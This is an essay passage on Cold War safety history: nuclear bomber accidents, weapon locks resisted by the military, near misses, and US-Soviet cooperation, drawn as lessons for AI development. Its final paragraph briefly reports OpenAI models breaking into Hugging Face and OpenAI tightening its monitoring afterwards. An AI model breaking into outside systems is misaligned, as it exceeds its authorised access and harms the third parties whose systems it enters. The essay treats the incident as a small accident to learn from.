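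Safety work on nuclear weapons proved its worth in two American bomber accidents. The air force kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1966, one of these bombers collided with a tanker aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares, and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off on the ground and scattered plutonium. In January 1968, another bomber crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs went off, but neither accident caused a nuclear explosion.

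Workers removed 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants from Palomares and 10,000 tons of snow, ice and debris from Thule. The air force reduced its flights with nuclear weapons after the Palomares accident and ended them the day after the Thule accident. By then long-range missiles had made the flights less useful, so the United States lost little by stopping them.

Designers also developed explosives that are much harder to set off by accident and cores that withstand fire, but they added these slowly. Of the 13 types of American weapon that Elliott lists for about 2005, nearly four decades after Palomares, only two had both features. Designers considered the safer explosive for the W88, a submarine-launched warhead, but they put performance first and rejected it because of its size and weight.

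### Locks that commanders did not want

Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher command. The United States developed them mainly because it was worried about its allies. Around 1960, members of Congress and scientists inspected nuclear weapons that the United States had placed with its NATO partners. They found bombs loaded on German and Turkish aircraft, with foreign pilots in the cockpits and a single American sentry.

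President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands in June 1962. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who thought the weapons could be fitted with existing hardware by August 1964 for about $23 million, less than 0.05 per cent of a year's defence spending. Wiesner expected the locks to stop a deranged individual and to deter troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis. He did not think they could defeat an organised group that had seized a weapon and had time to work on it.

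The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, had objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Wiesner replied that commanders could release the codes to officers in the field if necessary, restoring readiness to its existing level. The project received the highest national priority in March 1963, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

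Even so, the work of fitting the locks ran about 12 years late. When Greece and Turkey came into conflict over Cyprus in 1974, the defense secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons in Europe still had none, and the military took two more years to finish the job. Military resistance explains part of the delay, though engineers also had to design locks for many kinds of weapon.

Missiles on American soil raised the same conflict. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the main land-based missile until a feasibility study was ready. Defense Secretary McNamara later had the locks installed. But Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, reported in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the air force set every code to eight zeros so that the locks could not slow a launch, and that McNamara had never known. Blair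 dated the first real codes to 1977. The air force denied the story in 2014. If Blair is right, the locks gave almost no protection for over a decade.

Elliott argues that accidents led to most nuclear safety features and that politics led to the locks. The early one-point tests are an important exception to the first claim, but the evidence on the locks supports him. The weapons were in Europe because of the Soviet threat, and the military resisted anything that might delay their use for the same reason. Congress and the White House had to overcome that resistance.

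### Safety systems that added danger

The political scientist Scott Sagan searched American military records for near misses and described them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He wanted to know whether good organisations can run dangerous systems almost without error, or whether serious accidents are bound to happen when a system is complex and its parts are tightly linked. He moved towards the second view after studying the records.

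One of his examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American forces were on high alert. A guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots who believed war had begun ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

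The crash at Thule could have led to something worse than contamination. The bomber was there to watch over a radar station that would give early warning of a Soviet attack. If headquarters lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether it was still standing. Sagan pointed out that this precaution also created a danger. If the plane had crashed into the station and one of its bombs had exploded, headquarters would have lost both the radar and the crew, which would have looked like the start of a war.

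Sagan mainly blames features of organisations that would exist even without a rival, such as unexpected interactions between parts and a habit of hiding mistakes. But fear of a surprise attack made those features more dangerous. It kept weapons on alert, left leaders only minutes to check a warning and gave officers a reason to keep failures secret. In November 1979, staff at the American warning centre saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live system. The military again acted after the mistake, building a separate site for such tests.

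### What the rivals did together

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow. They used it during the Middle East war of 1967 to explain the movements of their fleets.

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each side promised to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and to tell the other immediately about any accident that could start a nuclear war. Each would also give advance notice of missile tests that would fly beyond its territory towards the other. The agreement did not limit the number of weapons or let inspectors check either side's safeguards. This made it easier to accept,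 and both sides benefited even if they trusted each other very little.

Sharing technology was harder, because explaining how a weapon's lock works might help somebody defeat it. American officials shared the idea of the locks but not their design. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviets would adopt something similar. It is unclear how much the speech influenced the controls the Soviets later built.

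The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated on space. A 1968 treaty obliges its members to help astronauts in distress, whichever country sent them. In 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, which required engineers from each country to examine the other's systems.

Cooperation of this kind can also lapse when relations worsen. NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has derailed official talks between the United States and China on nuclear security. Ten years earlier, the two countries had opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing. Experts still meet there, but they cannot commit their governments.

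### Where the safety work came from

| Safety work | How rivalry added to the danger | What prompted the work | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo redesign | A deadline for reaching the Moon | A fire, followed by pressure from Congress | After three deaths |
| Soyuz redesign | Pressure to catch up with the Americans | A crash | After one death |
| One-point safety | Demand for bombs ready for immediate use | Scientists' own concern | Before sealed bombs entered service |
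| Locks on weapons in Europe | Weapons spread among allies | Congress and the president | Years after the weapons arrived |
| End of flights with nuclear weapons | Fear of a surprise attack | Two crashes | After both |
| Hotline | A confrontation over Cuba | A near-disaster and negotiation | After the crisis |
| Agreement on accidents | Each side might mistake an accident for an attack | Negotiation | Before such a mistake started a war |

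Rivalry increased the amount of safety work in one sense, because nobody would have designed locks for thousands of warheads if the warheads had not been built. But in most of these cases rivalry contributed to the danger, and something else led people to deal with it. Apollo is the strongest case for a direct benefit, because NASA needed a safer capsule to win. The table cannot show whether rivalry raised safety's share of spending, because neither government kept the accounts needed to calculate it.

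Seven examples from two races are also a small and uneven sample. They include famous failures and successes but few dangers that engineers quietly removed, which would make safety work look more reactive than it was. American records are much fuller than Soviet ones. No superpower built Moon rockets and hydrogen bombs without a rival, so historians cannot compare these programmes with ones that faced no competition.

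The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weak evidence that the safeguards were adequate. If the chance of one had been 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had a 67 per cent chance of avoiding one for 40 years, or 45 per cent if the annual chance had been 2 per cent. In 1961, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a single safety mechanism kept one of its hydrogen bombs from detonating after all the others had failed.

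The accidents that did happen were small enough to learn from. Investigators could take apart the burnt Apollo capsule, and cleanup crews could scrape up the soil at Palomares. These failures were terrible for the people involved, but both countries could still correct the cause, as they would not have been able to after an accidental nuclear war. AI developers have also had small accidents. OpenAI, for example, tightened its monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face. But the Cold War record is no guarantee that the first serious failure of a far more capable system would be as small.
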